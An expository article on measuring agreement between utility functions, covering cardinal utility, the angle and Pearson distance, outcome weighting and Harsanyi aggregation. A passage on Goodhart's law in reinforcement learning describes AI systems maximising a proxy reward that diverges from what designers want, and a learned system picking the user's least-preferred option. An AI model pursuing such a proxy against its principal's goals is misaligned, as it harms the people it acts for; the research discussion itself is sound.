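# Measuring similarity and conflict between agents' utility functions

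## What a utility function is and what it leaves open

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. Economists use these functions to describe consumers and firms, political scientists to describe states, and computer scientists to specify what a program should pursue. When two such parties deal with each other, or one acts for the other, it matters how far their utility functions agree. An employer would like to know how closely a contractor's goals match the firm's, and someone who hands a task to an AI system has a similar concern. Researchers in several fields have proposed measures of this agreement, such as an angle, a correlation, a share of matching rankings, or a loss. These measures often conflict, partly because an agent's preferences determine less about its utility function than one might expect.

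### Rankings and lotteries

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes a traveller who likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok better and Cardiff best. Any three increasing numbers, such as 0, 1, 2 or 0, 1, 1000, represent this ranking. Economists call such an assignment of numbers an ordinal utility function. Over a finite set of options, an agent has one exactly when her preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent. Transitive means that if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, she likes C at least as much as A.

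Ordinal utilities are not enough to compare gambles. Suppose one gamble gives even odds of a prize with ordinal utility 2 or a prize with ordinal utility 4, and another gives even odds of 0 or 5. The first averages 3 and the second 2.5. Replacing the 5 with a 10 would leave the ranking of the prizes unchanged, but the second gamble would then average 5 and have the higher average.

To learn more about the traveller's preferences, we have to ask her about lotteries, which are sets of outcomes that each have a probability. We can offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, then adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, her utility for Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If we set Amsterdam's utility to 0 and Cardiff's to 1, Bangkok's is 3/4, which is the lottery's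 expected utility (¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1). The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested this method in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern built a theorem on it in 1944. The resulting utility function is cardinal, which means that the sizes of the differences between utilities are meaningful, as well as their order.

However, the figure of 3/4 records only which gambles the traveller would accept. *Game Theory* (2013), a Cambridge University Press textbook, treats the same function as an expression of a player's attitude to risk. We can't separate that attitude from how much she would enjoy Bangkok using only her choices among lotteries.

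Two people can rank outcomes identically and still choose differently between lotteries, so comparing only their rankings would miss the difference. A second traveller might rank the cities in the same order but become indifferent at a chance of 1/10. If both travellers must choose between Bangkok and a coin flip for Cardiff or Amsterdam, the first takes Bangkok, which has a utility of 0.75 against 0.5 for the coin flip. The second takes the coin flip, because Bangkok's utility for them is only 0.1.

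### What the theorem assumes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function if and only if her preferences satisfy four axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. The third, continuity, requires that if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to her as B. The fourth, independence, requires that if she likes B at least as much as A, she also likes "B with probability *p*, otherwise C" at least as much as "A with probability *p*, otherwise C", for any C.

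The proof constructs the utility function by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. By continuity, the agent is indifferent between any intermediate outcome and some lottery over those two, and the chance of the best outcome in that lottery becomes the intermediate outcome's utility. By independence, each prize in a more complicated lottery can be replaced with its equivalent lottery, which leaves a single lottery between the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome in this final lottery is the original lottery's expected utility, so the agent prefers whichever of two lotteries gives the higher chance. The argument doesn't require the agent to calculate anything or have a number in mind.

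All four axioms have critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions completeness by asking whether an agent should be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty. This worry disappears if "preference" just means what one would choose, since one must choose something. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, but strictly prefers A to C, will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to get A back. Continuity implies that an agent who prefers more money to less would accept some small enough risk of death for $10. Some people find this absurd and say they would never take such a risk, but they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a small risk of death.

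The most famous problem is with independence, and the economist Maurice Allais published it in 1953. It involves two choices, each settled by a draw from 100 tickets. In the first, one option pays $2,400 on every ticket, and the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. In the second, one option pays $2,400 on 34 tickets and the other pays $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the remaining tickets. Many people take the safe $2,400 in the first choice and the $2,500 option in the second. If the utility of nothing is 0, the first choice implies 0.34 × *u*($2,400) > 0.33 × *u*($2,500), after cancelling the 66 tickets that pay the same either way. The second choice implies the reverse inequality. No assignment of numbers satisfies both, so people with these preferences have no utility function over these prizes, and a measure that compares utility functions cannot be applied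 to them. For real people, and for anything else that chooses a little inconsistently, the function is an approximation.

### Scale, zero and subtraction

Even a perfectly consistent agent's preferences can be represented by more than one utility function. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, the traveller's Bangkok must be at 4, three quarters of the way up. The new function is *u*′ = 4*u* + 1, and it represents the same preferences as the old one. Multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant, which is called a positive affine transformation, always leaves the preferences unchanged. A negative multiplier would reverse them. The representation theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, gives a function "unique up to positive affine transformation". The encyclopedia's other entry uses "linear"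 for the same thing.

The preferences determine the ratios of gaps in utility. The gap between Amsterdam and Bangkok is three quarters of the gap between Amsterdam and Cardiff, whether the two gaps are written as 0.75 and 1 or as 3 and 4. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary.

Now try measuring a difference in preferences in the most obvious way, by subtracting one function from the other, outcome by outcome, and adding up the sizes of the differences. Apply this to the traveller and herself, on her two scales:

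| | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | Sum of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller, first scale | 0 | 0.75 | 1 | |
| Traveller, second scale | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8.25 from the first row |
| Traveller with opposite preferences | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 2.5 from the first row |

By this measure, the traveller is more than three times as far from herself as from somebody who disagrees with her about every pair of cities and every lottery over them. Other scales would give different results, and her preferences give no reason to choose one scale over another.

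A usable measure must therefore give the same result whichever equivalent utility function represents an agent's preferences. Many measures achieve this with a normalisation, a rule that picks one of the equivalent functions, such as the one that assigns 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. This makes the arithmetic well defined, but it does not establish that a utility of 1 is as good for one person as for another, which preferences alone cannot settle.

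### The same outcomes

Scale is only half of the difficulty. Two functions also need a common list of outcomes, and it is surprisingly easy to write down a list that looks common and isn't. Kant, in *The Critique of Practical Reason*, recalls a pledge that Francis I of France supposedly made to the Emperor Charles V: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also". Both of them wanted Milan. Kant was arguing against philosophers who took the universal desire for happiness as the basis of a universal law. Each person wants his own happiness, so what sounds like one shared wish is really a great many separate ones, and they may collide. (The joke may well be apocryphal. O'Toole (2017), in *Quote*, looked for the source of a version in which Charles is the speaker, and the citation he had found was from 1853, three centuries after the two rulers fought over the city.)

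In numbers, the joke comes out like this:

| Outcome | Francis | Charles |
|---|---|---|
| "I get Milan" | 1 | 1 |
| "The other one gets Milan" | 0 | 0 |
| Francis rules Milan | 1 | 0 |
| Charles rules Milan | 0 | 1 |

The monarchs have identical utility functions over the first two rows and exactly opposite ones over the last two. The last two rows are the right description for any question about conflict, because "I get Milan" refers to a different event depending on who says it, and only one monarch can have Milan. Before comparing two utility functions, one has to rewrite every outcome described with "I" or "mine" as a state of the world that both parties could recognise.

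On any pair of outcomes, two agents who each have a preference either agree completely or oppose each other completely, because rescaling removes any other difference between their utilities. Partial similarity, like that between Francis and Charles, therefore requires at least three outcomes.

### A principal and its agent

"Agent" has so far meant anyone with preferences who acts on them. In the phrase "principal and agent" it has a narrower sense: the principal is the party whose goals are to be served, and the agent is the party, a person or an AI system, that acts for it. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, with these utilities:

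| Outcome | Principal | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 |
| C | −1 | −3 |
| D | −3 | −1 |

The principal and the agent rank four of the six pairs of outcomes the same way, and disagree only about A against B and C against D. The correlation between the two columns is 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1. Comparing only the extremes would show no agreement, because the two have different favourites (A and B) and different worst outcomes (D and C).

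A principal may care less about any of this than about its regret, which is the utility it loses because the agent optimises a different goal from its own. If the agent can bring about whichever outcome it likes, it picks B, and the principal gets 1 where it could have had 3, a regret of 2. The principal's units are arbitrary, so that 2 means little until compared with the 6 units between its best and worst outcomes. An agent with exactly opposite preferences would cause a regret of 6, so this agent causes a third as much. The principal also does better with this agent than with an outcome drawn at random, which is worth 0 to it on average.

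All of these answers are correct, and they would change if different outcomes were available. If B were unavailable, the agent would choose A and the principal would lose nothing. If only A and B were available, the two would be as directly opposed as Francis and Charles were. Most measures therefore include, explicitly or implicitly, a set of outcome weights, which are the importance or probability given to each outcome in the comparison. Even counting all six pairs equally is a choice of weights.

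### When both parties choose

In the example, only the agent acts. *Game Theory* defines a game as a mathematical model of interactive decisions, in which every player tries to get the best outcome he can and knows that the others are doing the same. Each player picks a strategy, and the combination of strategies determines the outcome. The payoffs are the players' utilities for that outcome, so they can be rescaled in the same ways as any other utilities.

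One extreme is the zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's equal loss. In Milan, for example, the payoffs add up to 1 whoever wins, and subtracting a half from each player's numbers makes the sum zero without changing anyone's preferences. Multiplying Charles's numbers by ten would make the sum depend on who wins, but it wouldn't change the conflict, so a game should count as zero-sum if *some* choice of scales makes it so. The other extreme is the common-interest game, in which all players rank the outcomes, and lotteries over them, the same way.

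*Open problem how can we quantify player alignment in 2x2*, a thread on the discussion forum LessWrong, treats constant-sum and common-interest games as the ends of a scale and asks how to place every other two-player game between them. If every outcome gives both players the same fixed payoff, the game is both constant-sum and common-interest, so it belongs at both ends. Neither player prefers any outcome to another, and a measure that divides by the spread of the payoffs divides by zero.

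The standard example of a game between the extremes is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to cooperate or to defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff:

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Yet both players prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 3, to mutual defection, which gives each of them 1. The game has six pairs of outcomes, and this is the only pair that both players rank the same way.

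Contributors to the thread disagreed about how much conflict the prisoner's dilemma contains. One proposed ranking a player's options by how good they are for that player, ranking them again by how good they are for the other player, and comparing the two rankings. In the prisoner's dilemma the rankings are exact opposites, so the players are maximally unaligned by this measure. The same contributor noted that their alignment is medium under a rival proposal. Another commenter questioned whether a single number can describe the game, because a player who always cooperates seems aligned with a partner who always defects, but the partner does not seem aligned in return.

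## The angle between two utility functions

In the earlier example, the principal's utilities for A, B, C and D form the list (3, 1, −1, −3), and the agent's form the list (1, 3, −3, −1). A list of *m* numbers is a vector, which one can picture as an arrow in *m*-dimensional space, and any two arrows have an angle between them. The direction of each arrow depends on the agent's preferences and also on the arbitrary position of zero on the agent's utility scale. We must therefore adjust the vectors before we can take a small angle to mean similar preferences.

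### From utilities to a direction

The cosine of the angle between two vectors is their inner product (multiply matching entries and add up the results) divided by the product of their lengths. Suppose someone adds 10 to all eight utilities, which changes nobody's preferences. The lists become (13, 11, 9, 7) and (11, 13, 7, 9). Their inner product is 412 and each has length √420, so the cosine is 412/420, or 0.98, which would suggest near-perfect agreement. But an agent with preferences exactly opposite to the principal's, (7, 9, 11, 13), would still have a cosine of 0.90, because the added 10 is large compared with the differences between the utilities.

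Subtracting each list's mean from its entries solves this without changing which lotteries the agent prefers. *Towards Case-Based Preference Elicitation* (2013) writes a lottery's expected utility as the inner product of a vector of probabilities and a vector of utilities. Switching from one lottery to another raises some probabilities and lowers others, and the changes add up to zero. Subtracting a constant from every utility therefore has no effect on whether the switch is worth making. *Geometry on the Utility Space* (Durand, Kloeckner and colleagues, 2015) calls what remains after subtracting the mean a "gradient of preference", an arrow pointing towards the lotteries the agent likes better.

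A vector's length reflects only the choice of unit, so we next divide each vector by its length. In the example, both means are already zero and both lengths are √20, or about 4.47. The principal's vector becomes (0.67, 0.22, −0.22, −0.67) and the agent's becomes (0.22, 0.67, −0.67, −0.22). Each pair of matching entries multiplies to 0.15, so the inner product is 0.6. This is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is about 53°.

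For any utility vectors *u* and *v*, with means *ū* and *v̄*, the whole procedure fits in one formula:

*r* = Σ(*u*ᵢ − *ū*)(*v*ᵢ − *v̄*) / √[Σ(*u*ᵢ − *ū*)² × Σ(*v*ᵢ − *v̄*)²]

The cosine of the angle between two centred utility functions is their Pearson correlation, which statisticians usually define as the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations. Van Dongen and Enright (2012) point out this equivalence in *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations*. Applying a positive affine transformation to either function doesn't change the correlation. It is 1 when preferences are identical (an angle of 0°), 0 when the angle is 90°, and −1 when preferences are opposite (180°).

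The angle picks up differences that a comparison of rankings misses. The two travellers, who ranked the three cities identically but gave Bangkok utilities of 0.75 and 0.1, have a correlation of 0.76 and an angle of 41°. With more outcomes, the angle can be much larger. One person might care only about getting the best of 101 outcomes, and another only about avoiding the worst. They never rank two outcomes in opposite orders, yet their correlation is 0.01 (with *m* outcomes, it is 1/(*m* − 1)). Such a low correlation seems right, because the two would make very different choices. Offered either a middling outcome for certain or a coin flip between the best and the worst, the first person would choose the coin flip and the second wouldn't.

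### Turning the angle into a distance

The angle is a distance in the mathematical sense. It is never negative, it is zero only for identical preferences, and it is the same in both directions. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, so the angle between two utility functions is never larger than the sum of their angles to a third. Van Dongen and Enright derive this inequality from a proposition in Euclid's *Elements*, using the fact that any three vectors fit inside a three-dimensional space.

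The triangle inequality is useful when the true goal is hard to consult, a case considered in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020). One can build a stand-in for the goal once, measure its distance from the true goal, and compare everything else to the stand-in. If a survey captures a principal's preferences to within 10°, and an agent is within 15° of the survey, the agent is within 25° of the principal.

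Unlike the angle, one minus the correlation can violate the triangle inequality. Suppose three friends are choosing between films A, B and C. Ann only wants to see C, with utilities (0, 0, 1). Ben is equally happy with B or C, with (0, 1, 1). Cat only wants B, with (0, 1, 0). Ben's correlation with each of the others is 0.5, so his distance from each is also 0.5. Ann and Cat have a correlation of −0.5, so they are 1.5 apart, which is more than the total distance of 1 through Ben. The angle between Ben and each of the others is 60°, and the angle between Ann and Cat is 120°, which equals the sum of the other two.

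The Pearson distance, as Gleave and colleagues define it, avoids the problem. Place the two normalised vectors on a sphere of radius 1 and measure the straight line between their tips. Its squared length is 1 + 1 − 2*r*, since each vector has length 1 and their inner product is *r*. Half of that line's length is

√[(1 − *r*)/2] = sin(*θ*/2)

where *θ* is the angle. (Van Dongen and Enright's text gives the full line as √2 sin(*θ*/2), which is a slip. At 180° the line is a diameter, with length 2.) *STARC* (2023), a paper on comparing the goals of AI systems, uses the same identity between the Pearson distance and half the straight-line distance. The name can cause confusion, because *Pearson Distance is not a Distance* (2019) applies it to one minus the correlation. That paper shows that one minus the correlation is not a distance but its square root is.

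| Correlation | Angle | Pearson distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 0 |
| 0.99 | 8° | 0.07 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 53° | 0.45 |
| 0 | 90° | 0.71 |
| −1 | 180° | 1 |

The three columns always rank pairs of agents by similarity in the same order, but they give different impressions of how similar a pair is. A correlation of 0.9 sounds close to perfect, yet the corresponding angle is more than a quarter of the way to 90°.

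Some statistical distances also treat a correlation of −1 as perfect similarity. Van Dongen and Enright describe one, equal to sin *θ*, that is small for both strongly correlated and strongly anti-correlated objects. A biologist looking for genes that vary together might want that, but it would be a bad way to compare utility functions because an agent and its exact opponent would be at distance zero.

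### Why this angle rather than another

Subtracting the mean and dividing by the length is one of many normalisations. Setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1 is another, and it gives different distances. Durand and colleagues asked whether any normalisation deserves special status. Their question came from voting theory, where a standard model called the Impartial Culture has each voter draw a ranking of the candidates at random, with every ranking equally likely. To extend the model from rankings to utilities, they needed to define what it means to spread voters evenly over all possible preferences, which requires a way to measure distance between preferences.

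With four candidates, centring removes one dimension and scaling removes another, so the possible preferences cover the surface of an ordinary ball. More candidates give a sphere of higher dimension. Durand and colleagues considered every Riemannian metric on this space. A Riemannian metric assigns a length to each tiny step, with lengths varying smoothly from place to place, and the distance between two points is the length of the shortest path between them. They proved that, for four or more outcomes, only the "round" metric meets two conditions, up to a choice of unit. This metric measures distance along the surface of the sphere, so the distance between two points equals the angle between them.

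Durand and colleagues motivate one of the conditions by imagining Betty gradually persuading Alice to adopt her preferences. If the two already agree about a pair of lotteries, it would be odd for Alice to change her mind about that pair on the way and then change it back. The condition requires that the shortest path between two agents consist of exactly those preferences that respect everything they agree on. Durand and colleagues show that these are the preferences you get by adding the two utility functions with positive weights. In the running example, the halfway point is (1, 1, −1, −1), about 27° from each party. Someone with these utilities prefers A and B to C and D, as the principal and agent both do, and is indifferent between A and B, about which the principal and agent disagree.

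The other condition is symmetry. Relabeling the outcomes in the same way for both agents must not change the distance between them, because no outcome is special in advance.

The proof relies on a nineteenth-century theorem of Eugenio Beltrami, which implies that a space whose shortest paths are these straight mixtures must have the same curvature everywhere. Since the space of preferences has the overall shape of a sphere, that curvature must be positive. Many metrics still remain, because any inner product on the centred vectors produces one with the right shortest paths. Symmetry between the outcomes then leaves only the ordinary inner product, in which every outcome counts equally.

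Agents with exactly opposite preferences are an exception to the agreement condition, because no path between them preserves all their agreements, which are their shared indifferences. For example, if Alice cares only about the chance that candidate 1 wins, and Betty has the opposite preferences, neither cares how the remaining probability is split between the other candidates. Any path from Alice to Betty passes through an agent who does care about that split.

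The theorem fails with three outcomes. The possible preferences form a circle, with only two routes between any two points, so the agreement condition rules out much less. Durand and colleagues give a counterexample that uses the scale from 0 to 1, on which every preference over three outcomes lies on one of six edges of a cube. Distance measured along these edges satisfies both conditions but isn't proportional to the angle. Moving a traveller's utility for Bangkok from 0 to 0.25 covers the same length of edge as moving it from 0.25 to 0.5, but the angles are 13.9° and 16.1°. For the travellers and their three cities, the theorem is therefore no reason to prefer the angle.

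Total indifference has to be left out whatever the number of outcomes, because subtracting the mean from an indifferent agent's utilities leaves a vector of zeros, which has no direction. Assigning indifference an angle of, say, 90° from everything does not fix this. Rescaling can bring any agent's vector as close to zero as one likes, so every preference is arbitrarily close to indifference, and Durand and colleagues note that no distance can be consistent with that.

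Durand and colleagues also warn that this normalisation, like any other, doesn't make utilities comparable across people. In their example, one voter's normalised utility for candidate 3 is −0.71 and another's is −0.79, but this doesn't mean the second voter dislikes the candidate more.

### Giving outcomes different weights

Symmetry makes less sense for a list of outcomes that somebody happened to write down than for an election, where favouring a candidate in advance would be unfair. Suppose the list's author splits A and B into ten variants each (A on a Monday, A on a Tuesday and so on), so that the list has 22 entries, and neither the principal nor the agent cares about the day. Their preferences haven't changed, but the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0.14, because the outcomes on which they disagree now take up more of the list.

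Explicit outcome weights avoid this dependence on the length of each description. Give each outcome *x* a weight *w*(*x*), with the weights adding up to 1, and use them for both the means and the inner product. If outcomes vary continuously, like temperatures or sums of money, the sums become integrals:

⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = ∫ (*u*(*x*) − *ū*)(*v*(*x*) − *v̄*) *w*(*x*) d*x*, where *ū* = ∫ *u*(*x*) *w*(*x*) d*x*, and likewise for *v̄*

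The correlation is ⟨*u*, *v*⟩ / √(⟨*u*, *u*⟩⟨*v*, *v*⟩), and the angle and the Pearson distance follow from it as before. As long as every outcome has some weight, the shortest paths still preserve agreements, and the only property lost is the symmetry.

Suppose two people share an office whose temperature can range from 16° to 24°C. One always wants it warmer, with utility *u*(*x*) = *x*. The other wants exactly 20°, with *v*(*x*) = −(*x* − 20)². With *t* = *x* − 20 and equal weight on every temperature, the centred functions are *t* and 16/3 − *t*². Their product at *t* cancels their product at −*t*, so the integral is zero and the angle is 90°. The same two utility functions have a correlation of 0.97 in winter, when the heating can't get the room above 20° and both people want more heat, and −0.97 in summer, when the room never gets below 20°.

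The principal and the agent are just as sensitive to the weights. If only A and B are available, their correlation is −1, and if only A and C are available, it is +1. The table shows what happens in between if A and B share one part of the weight equally, and C and D share the rest equally:

| Total weight on A and B | Correlation | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6 | 53° |
| 80% | 0.44 | 64° |
| 90% | 0.18 | 80° |
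| 95% | −0.14 | 98° |
| 99% | −0.73 | 137° |
| 100% | −1 | 180° |

If two agents rank one pair of outcomes the same way and another pair in opposite ways, their correlation can take any value from −1 to +1, depending on how the outcomes are weighted. Putting all the weight on the agreed pair gives +1, putting it all on the disputed pair gives −1, and shifting weight gradually from one pair to the other gives every value in between. A reported angle therefore means little without the weights used to compute it.

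### Which weights to use

Equal weights are the usual default, and they became the subject of a dispute over *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being good when people start aiming at it. The paper studies AI systems that learn to maximise a reward function, a rule that scores each step of a task. It explains the law using the angle between the reward function the designers want and the proxy they give the system. A forum post by the same team, with the same title, explains that the smaller the angle, the less likely it is that increasing the proxy reward will eventually reduce the true reward.

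A commenter on the post objected that Goodhart's law isn't about proxies that are slightly off. If a proxy is within some small error of the true utility everywhere, the outcome that maximises the proxy is at most twice that error worse than the best one. The classic failures look different. When the British paid a bounty for dead snakes, people farmed snakes, and once farms existed the bounty didn't even roughly track what the British wanted. Some invented numbers make this concrete:

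| Outcome | Bounties collected | Value to the government |
|---|---|---|
| No hunting | 0 | 0 |
| Some hunting | 1 | 1 |
| Heavy hunting | 2 | 2 |
| Snake farms | 10 | −1 |

The two columns have a correlation of 1 without farms. If farms get a weight of one in a thousand because nobody has thought of them yet, the correlation is still 0.92. With equal weights on all four outcomes, it is −0.65.

OliverHayman, a co-author of the paper, replied that in many examples of Goodhart's law, two reward functions seem close under the behaviour people expect but are far apart under the paper's measure, which weights all states and actions equally. He conceded that equal weights are probably quite far from anything seen in practice, but argued that realistic behaviour visits only a small number of states, while equal weights test whether two functions are similar across most states. Another participant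 found equal weights a strange choice, since two functions could agree on a vast number of improbable states, disagree on the few likely ones, and still count as closely aligned.

The snake example supports that worry, because equal weights revealed the effect of the farms only because the list of outcomes was short. If the list instead had 333 variants of each kind of hunting outcome and a single entry for farms, equal weights would give 0.92 again. Equal weights suit cases like elections, where there is a natural list of options and a reason to be neutral between them. They are also a reasonable start when we know nothing about where two goals will be applied, provided someone has thought about which outcomes to list.

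Weighting outcomes by their probability removes the dependence on how the outcomes are listed, since splitting an outcome into variants also splits its probability. But we then have to choose whose probabilities to use, and from when. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a philosophy article on putting different people's utilities or different moral theories on a common scale, addresses the same question, because the variance of a utility function also depends on how much each option counts. The article advises against using a decision-maker's current beliefs, since the comparison would then shift whenever she learned something. It proposes using her fundamental prior instead, the probabilities she would assign before seeing any evidence. This prior is stable, but hardly anyone could write theirs down.

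Probability weights are also a problem when one of the parties controls the outcome. Anyone who knows that the agent in the running example will choose B should give B a probability of 1. Both utility functions then have zero variance, so their correlation is undefined. Probability weights work best for parties who face the same future and have little control over it, such as two farmers waiting for rain.

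When an agent does have control, it is better to consider which outcomes it can bring about. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers A to B to C and a system that has learned to prefer A to C to B. With equally spaced utilities, their correlation is 0.5. While A is available, the system picks it, as the user would want. If A becomes unavailable, the correlation over B and C is −1, and the system picks C, the user's least favourite. Gleave and colleagues therefore recommend giving weight to every plausible event, including those that never occur in training but might occur once the system is in use. They also report that their own distance between reward functions gave similar results across a range of such weights, so the exact weights may matter less once every realistic event has some weight. This approach suits a principal deciding whether to delegate, but the principal needs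 to know what the agent can do and could easily give zero weight to a possible outcome such as snake farms.

Restricting the comparison further, to only the options in the decision at hand, discards the stakes. *Statistical normalization methods* gives the example of a choice between lying and telling the truth, which might matter little to a utilitarian and a great deal to a Kantian. Rescaling each theory's values within that single choice removes this difference. Likewise, the correlation over any two options that two agents rank in opposite order is −1, whether they are disagreeing about lunch or about going to war.

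Over a wider set of outcomes, the correlation already partly accounts for stakes, because it multiplies each outcome's distances from the two means, so extreme outcomes count for more. Suppose two politicians want opposite budgets and both dread a nuclear war, with utilities (1, 0, −100) and (0, 1, −100) for the two budgets and the war. With equal weights, the angle between their utility functions is about 1°. If the war gets a weight of one in a million and the budgets share the rest equally, the correlation is −0.92. The 1° angle is relevant for judging whether either politician can be trusted with nuclear weapons, but the correlation of −0.92 is the one to use for predicting their votes on the budget. Adding extra weight to high-stakes outcomes would shift the comparison further towards the war, which the formula already emphasises, and someone would have to decide whose stakes to use.

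## Combining utility functions: scales, weights and compromise

Two people who know the angle between their utility functions may still have to make a choice together, such as which holiday to book. To choose as consistently as a single agent, a group needs a utility function of its own. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under two assumptions, this function must be a weighted sum of the members' utility functions.

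### Harsanyi's theorem

One assumption is that every member maximises expected utility and so does the group. The other is that the group respects unanimity. If every member likes one lottery at least as much as another, so does the group, and if at least one of them also strictly prefers it, the group strictly prefers it. Economists call this the Pareto principle. Harsanyi's theorem, in the version that Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, set out, is that the group's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the members' functions:

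*g*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*) + constant

All the weights are positive. For a population large enough to treat as a continuum, the sum becomes an integral, ∫ *w*(*i*) *u*ᵢ(*x*) d*i*.

Neither assumption mentions adding anything up, so it is worth seeing where the sum comes from. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). Ann's utility for an apple is *a*, and Bob's for a strawberry is *s*. The group's utility is 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. Now compare two coin flips:

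| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First coin flip | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Second coin flip | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

In both coin flips, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. Each is indifferent between the two flips, so the group must be too. Since the group's utility for two coconuts is 0, its utility for "apple and strawberry" must equal the sum of its utilities for "apple and coconut" and "coconut and strawberry".

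When Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, only Ann's preferences count, so the group's utility for "apple and coconut" is *a* × *w*, where *w* is the group's utility for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. Bob's part is *s* × *v*, where *v* is the group's utility for giving Ann a coconut and Bob a banana. The total is *aw* + *sv*.

Someone who cares about equality could object to the first step, because the second coin flip always leaves one person with a coconut while the other eats something better, and the first flip never does. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention critics who accept unanimity about final outcomes but reject it for lotteries, a position that would block the argument. The argument also works only if every combination of fruit is possible. Harsanyi's own proof relied on this assumption without stating it. Later proofs avoid it, but their weights may not be unique.

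The sums with positive weights form a cone, which for two members is the wedge between their arrows. If we ignore length, the wedge becomes the shortest path between the two sets of preferences, the one Alice followed when Betty gradually persuaded her. The theorem implies that the group's preferences lie on that path, at a point determined by the weights.

Suppose the principal and the agent from the running example, with utilities (3, 1, −1, −3) and (1, 3, −3, −1) for outcomes A to D, form a group with utilities (1.5, 0.5, −1.5, −0.5). Whenever both members prefer one outcome to another, so does the group. But the group's arrow lies outside the wedge, so it must violate unanimity about some lotteries. For example, a coin flip between A and D and a coin flip between B and C are both worth 0 to each member. The group values them at 0.5 and −0.5, so it prefers the first even though both members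 are indifferent.

Few real groups respect unanimity perfectly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) proves that if a group violates unanimity by at most a fixed margin, its utility function stays within half that margin of a weighted sum of its members' utility functions.

Differences in belief make aggregation harder, because a group that maximises expected utility then cannot respect every unanimous preference. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) illustrates this with two gentlemen who both want a duel because each is 85% sure he would win. If the group averages their utilities and beliefs, it rejects the duel. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler recovered the weighted sum of utilities by requiring the group to respect unanimity only when it doesn't rest on conflicting beliefs.

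### Two ways to set the scales

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights, and "equal weights" has no meaning until we choose each member's scale. Adding the principal's and the agent's utilities gives (4, 4, −4, −4), so the group is indifferent between A and B. Multiplying the agent's utilities by ten doesn't change the agent's preferences, but the sum becomes (13, 31, −31, −13) and the group chooses B.

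Range normalisation sets each member's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1 before adding the members' utilities. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived this rule from weakened versions of the conditions in Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about voting. Arrow required the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how members rank those two, but Dhillon and Mertens let it also depend on the strength of members' preferences.

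Karni and Weymark reached the same rule by adding an impartiality condition to Harsanyi's assumptions. Under this condition, the group must be indifferent if two members have opposite preferences of equal strength and nobody else cares. They measure strength as a difference on the 0–1 scale, which is a difference in the chance of getting one's best outcome rather than one's worst.

Variance normalisation instead subtracts each member's mean utility and divides by the standard deviation, as the correlation formula does. This gives every member an arrow of the same length, so the arrow for an equally weighted sum of two members' utilities points exactly halfway between theirs. Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed this method in *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences* (2013). He defended it again with William MacAskill and Toby Ord in *Statistical normalization methods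 in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, arguing that it gives everyone an equal say.

Their argument starts from a member who is indifferent between all outcomes and so has no influence on the sum. We can therefore measure a member's influence by the distance from their utility vector to the nearest vector whose entries are all equal, which represents indifference. Under Euclidean distance, that nearest vector has the member's mean utility in every entry, and the distance is √Σ(*u*ᵢ − *ū*)². This is proportional to the standard deviation, so members have equal influence only if their utilities have equal variance.

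The conclusion depends on the choice of distance. If we measure distance by the largest difference between two vectors in any one entry, the distance to indifference is half the member's range, and the same argument supports the 0–1 scale. MacAskill and colleagues concede that Euclidean distance isn't obviously correct, although it is the only one in its family that treats all directions alike.

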